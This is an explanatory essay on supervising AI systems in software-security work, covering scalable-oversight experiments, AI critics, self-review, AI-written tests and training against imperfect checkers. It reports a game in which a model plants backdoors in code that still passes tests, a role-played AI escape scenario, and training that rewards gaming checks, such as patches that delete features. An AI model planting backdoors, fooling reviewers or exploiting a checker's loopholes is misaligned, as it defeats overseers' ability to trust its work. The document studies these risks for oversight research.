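Checking a random sample of an AI system's answers can tell a supervisor a good deal about its average work, but little about whether it made one disastrous mistake. Sampling is therefore much better suited to testing a claim that most of a scanner's findings are real than a claim that a program has no exploitable flaw. If a program has 10,000 functions and the AI has misjudged one, the second claim may be false, but 300 random checks have only a 3% chance of including that function.

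### Experiments with weaker checkers

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike applies the argument to code. People are bad at finding all the bugs in a large AI-written program. If a second model points out possible bugs, people can more easily judge whether each one is real. In 2024 OpenAI trained models called critics to point out bugs. Human reviewers working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist.

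In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as the gap in ability grows, using games in which one model tried to get something past another. In the code-review game, the first model altered a short Python program so that it still passed its tests but gave a wrong answer to at least one input. The second model read the program and judged whether it was suspicious.

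The researchers had many pairs of models play and gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess, for its skill in each role. They compared these ratings with the models' general ability, taken from a public ranking based on people's preferences between chatbots' answers. They fitted lines to the results and used them to calculate how often supervision would succeed when the strongest model was 400 points above the first supervisor in general ability.

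| Game | What the supervisor has to do | Calculated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one hostile player through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice that somebody has tampered with a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

These rates are for supervision in stages, where a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply. If each of three stages succeeds 80% of the time, all three succeed only 51% of the time.

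The 10% for code review looks pessimistic compared with the games the models actually played, where even the strongest attackers won little more than half of their games against the weakest reviewers. The altered programs were also much simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people, so the result is weak evidence of how a reviewer would do against something like the XZ backdoor. It is better evidence that a method of supervision can succeed in one setting and fail in another. In the code game, greater general ability helped the attackers more than the reviewers. In debate, stronger judges did better on one set of questions while stronger debaters did not, although neither side improved much on another set.

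Experiments suggest that the kind of help people get from AI matters. In Bono's trial at Microsoft, when the AI wrongly labeled malicious emails as harmless, analysts who saw those labels missed far more of the emails than analysts without AI. In an experiment by Basque and colleagues, some participants lost time on a nonexistent memory flaw that an AI had suggested.

Both groups received wrong advice, but with different consequences. A false report of a flaw wastes a reviewer's time but provides something specific to check, whereas a false assurance that the program is clean removes the reason to look. OpenAI's critic models mostly helped by pointing out possible flaws, so good results with them don't show that people can safely rely on an AI's opinion that a program is clean.

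### When the reviewer shares the author's mistakes

If people can't check every answer, another AI system could check them. How much this helps depends on whether the second system makes the same mistakes as the one that wrote the answers.

Suppose an AI system writes 100 patches, 10 of them wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of wrong patches. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the system's, two wrong patches get through. But if five of the 10 come from a misunderstanding the reviewer shares, it misses all five and one of the others, so six get through. A test using wrong patches written by others would still show that the reviewer catches 80%. This is why Catalini and colleagues argue that having AI verify AI can create false confidence.

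*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) provides some of the best recent data on AI systems that check their own work. Galea Curmi and Wilde tested 24 combinations of models and supporting software on a production program that passes requests to language models. Each combination searched about 150 files twice, and each model then reviewed its own findings in a separate session.

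The models explicitly rejected 1,232 findings. A later review judged that 680 of these (55%) were real, 541 were false and 11 were uncertain. The models lost fewer than 680 real problems, because a model often rejected one report of a problem after accepting another. With these duplicates removed, the models kept 3,979 real findings and lost 455, or about 10%, counting a problem once for each combination that found it. These figures include ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities.

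The self-review also let many false findings through. Among the security findings the models kept, the share that didn't survive later review ranged from 5.5% to 34.5%. Self-review reduced people's work, but a finding it rejected was still more likely to be real than false. Self-review did more damage in Tsegai and colleagues' test on security alarms, where it introduced several times as many errors as it corrected.

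Using different models can catch flaws that one of them misses. Across all the runs, Galea Curmi and Wilde confirmed 265 distinct security flaws. The best combination found 160 of them (60.4%) in its two runs, and 38 flaws (14.3%) were found by only one model. Results also varied between runs of the same model, with an average run finding between 68% and 91% of the flaws the model found in two.

Adding more models doesn't help when they all lack the same information. The paper reports that the models usually rated flaws as more severe than the maintainers of the affected software did, partly because the models couldn't see all the other protections in place. Several models could therefore agree on a severity rating that is too high.

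*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tests whether disagreement between two models can reveal errors when nobody knows the right answer. One model answers a question, and a second model reads the answer. The researchers calculate how likely the second model would have been to write the same words. If the first model confidently but wrongly says that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, the second may give "1942" a low probability, which serves as a warning.

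On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the second model's warning was stronger for a wrong answer than for a right one 73% of the time on average. Using the first model's own uncertainty as the warning gave 59%, and guessing would give 50%. On these questions, the second model didn't have to be more capable than the first, and a different model of similar size could work well. But the test covered only seven small models and included no security tasks. The method also can't detect an error that both models would make, and a score of 73% leaves many errors without a clear warning.

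Old information is a likely source of shared errors. Davidson and colleagues trained eight models on invented facts and later on updated versions of them. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked to check an answer, they accepted both the new one and the old one. Security information changes often, as when Apache raised its severity score for a Log4j flaw within days. A reviewer model that had learned both scores might approve a report containing either.

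### When AI writes the test

Developers also use AI to write the tests that check whether other work is correct. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared how well models judge a program with how well they write tests for it. The models judged programs fairly well, scoring 0.74 to 0.90 on a measure that combines precision and recall. But the tests they wrote accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, because the models often added requirements that the task didn't mention.

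The researchers also gave models lists of acceptable answers and had them look for mistakes. The models noticed a wrong extra answer six to seven times as often as a missing one. A reviewer can see an extra answer on the page and question it, but has to think of a missing one independently. Reviewers face the same difficulty with a threat model that leaves out an attacker, or a specification that leaves out a requirement.

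One remedy was to discard any test set that rejected a program known to be correct. This reduced wrongful rejections to 5% or less, but left only 5% to 39% of the test sets.

These results are for models that answered without reasoning first. With reasoning, GPT-5.1 almost closed the gap when a short rule defined the right answers. Reasoning helped less reliably with writing tests for programs, which nobody had reduced to a short rule.

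### Training on a check

Wei argues that the easier an answer is to check, the easier it is to train AI to produce it. He lists five helpful properties:

- Everyone agrees on which answers are good.
- A check takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The result closely follows the quality of the answer.
- Answers can be ranked, not just passed or failed.

A crash that a memory-error detector confirms has the first four properties, while a judgment about which government ordered an attack has almost none of them. If Wei is right, training will improve AI more quickly at finding crashes than at judging whether they matter. Curl's experience with OSS Scanner fits this prediction, although other causes could explain it.

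An imperfect check can also lose its value when developers use it to choose among many answers. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) show this in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* with very short programs meant to turn certain numbers into others. They generated random candidates and selected the one a checker scored highest. One checker ran each program and counted how many of eight outputs were right. The other was trained on examples to predict this count from the program's text.

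With a single candidate, programs got about 8% of the outputs right. With 2,048 candidates, the checker that ran the programs selected ones that got 83% right. The learned checker's selections improved up to about 512 candidates and then got worse, falling to 10% at 2,048. Its scores kept rising, so a developer who looked only at those would have thought the selections were still improving.

This happens because the highest score can come from a good program or from a bad one that the checker overrates, and a larger set contains more of both. In a simple statistical model, the expected quality of the selected answer is

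*ρ* × (expected highest score),

where *ρ* is the correlation between score and quality and both have the same scale. With a correlation of 0.5, selection achieves half the improvement that a perfect checker would. The formula predicts slower progress but not the fall, which requires mistakes that get worse among the highest scores. In a larger version of the experiment, the results levelled off instead of falling, so a collapse is not inevitable. In a separate small training run, however, real performance fell by 90% while a fixed learned checker's scores rose.

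Training a model to write patches that pass a project's tests could likewise reward it for deleting features, as GenProg's patches often did. Checks that run the program are harder to fool than opinions formed by reading its code, but only if they measure the right thing. If an oracle has a loophole, such as the one Antiproof guards against, training on it would teach an agent to use the loophole instead of finding flaws.

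### How reliable a check has to be

Part of the argument between Wentworth and Christiano is about how many mistakes a supervisor has to catch. Christiano says that delegation to AI needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud, not a very high one. Suppose that a check catches each dishonest act 30% of the time. A system that cheats on ten separate occasions will be caught at least once with a probability of

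1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%.

That may be enough to discover that the system is untrustworthy before it does much harm. But a system that plants one backdoor has a 70% chance of going undetected, and an attacker may need only one. The ten chances also have to be independent. If the check can't detect a certain kind of cheating, a system can repeat it indefinitely.

The same check can be good enough for one decision and not for another. A developer might let an AI system report crashes after a modest check, because a mistake usually wastes a maintainer's time. Letting the system approve its own changes to a remote-login program would require much better evidence, because a single mistake could expose every machine that runs the program.

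### Security as a testbed

Christiano comes closest to calling security a testbed for scalable oversight, though none of these writers does so explicitly. He suggests looking for hard-to-check claims in fields where people can eventually learn the answer, and gives software vulnerabilities as an example. A tester can attack the system and find out who was right.

Security also suits this research because its claims range from crashes that a machine can confirm in seconds to claims of absence that may never be settled. Researchers can therefore compare methods of supervision at many levels of difficulty. Experts are available to grade the results, as Bowman and colleagues' experiments require, and Aonzo and colleagues recruited both experts and novices for their malware game. Real attackers provide a further test, because Wentworth's objection is strongest when somebody is trying to deceive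 the checker, as the people behind XZ's backdoor and evasive malware were.

Researchers can most easily score claims that were already easy to check. For instance, they can use SRE-Bench to score answers about what a program does, but not about whether the computer's owner agreed to it. A supervision method that does well on such benchmarks may still fail on the judgments where people most need help.

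Much of the necessary context is also unwritten, such as what the university analysts in Banstola and colleagues' study knew about students' private connections. Including this context in a benchmark makes the task easier than real work, but leaving it out makes the task partly a guess.

Published answers can end up in a model's training data. Galea Curmi and Wilde point out that many benchmarks use known vulnerabilities with public advisories and fixes, so a model may repeat an answer from its training data instead of finding the flaw. They avoided this by choosing a program whose flaws were not yet public, although the models may still have been trained on its source code. Benchmarks built on known flaws also often score only the flaw in the answer key, so a model gets no credit for finding other real ones.

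Expert checks on real findings can mislead if somebody selected the findings first. Schneier on Security discusses 198 cases in which contractors reviewed the severity Claude Mythos Preview had assigned and agreed 89% of the time. Without the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output, readers can't tell how typical those cases are. The article adds that such models do best on material like their training data, which includes much widely used open-source software. Good results there may not carry over to a company's private code.

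The answers that emerge later are incomplete too, because attacks reveal only some of reviewers' mistakes. So researchers who score only the cases with known answers will learn more about discovered mistakes than about undiscovered ones.
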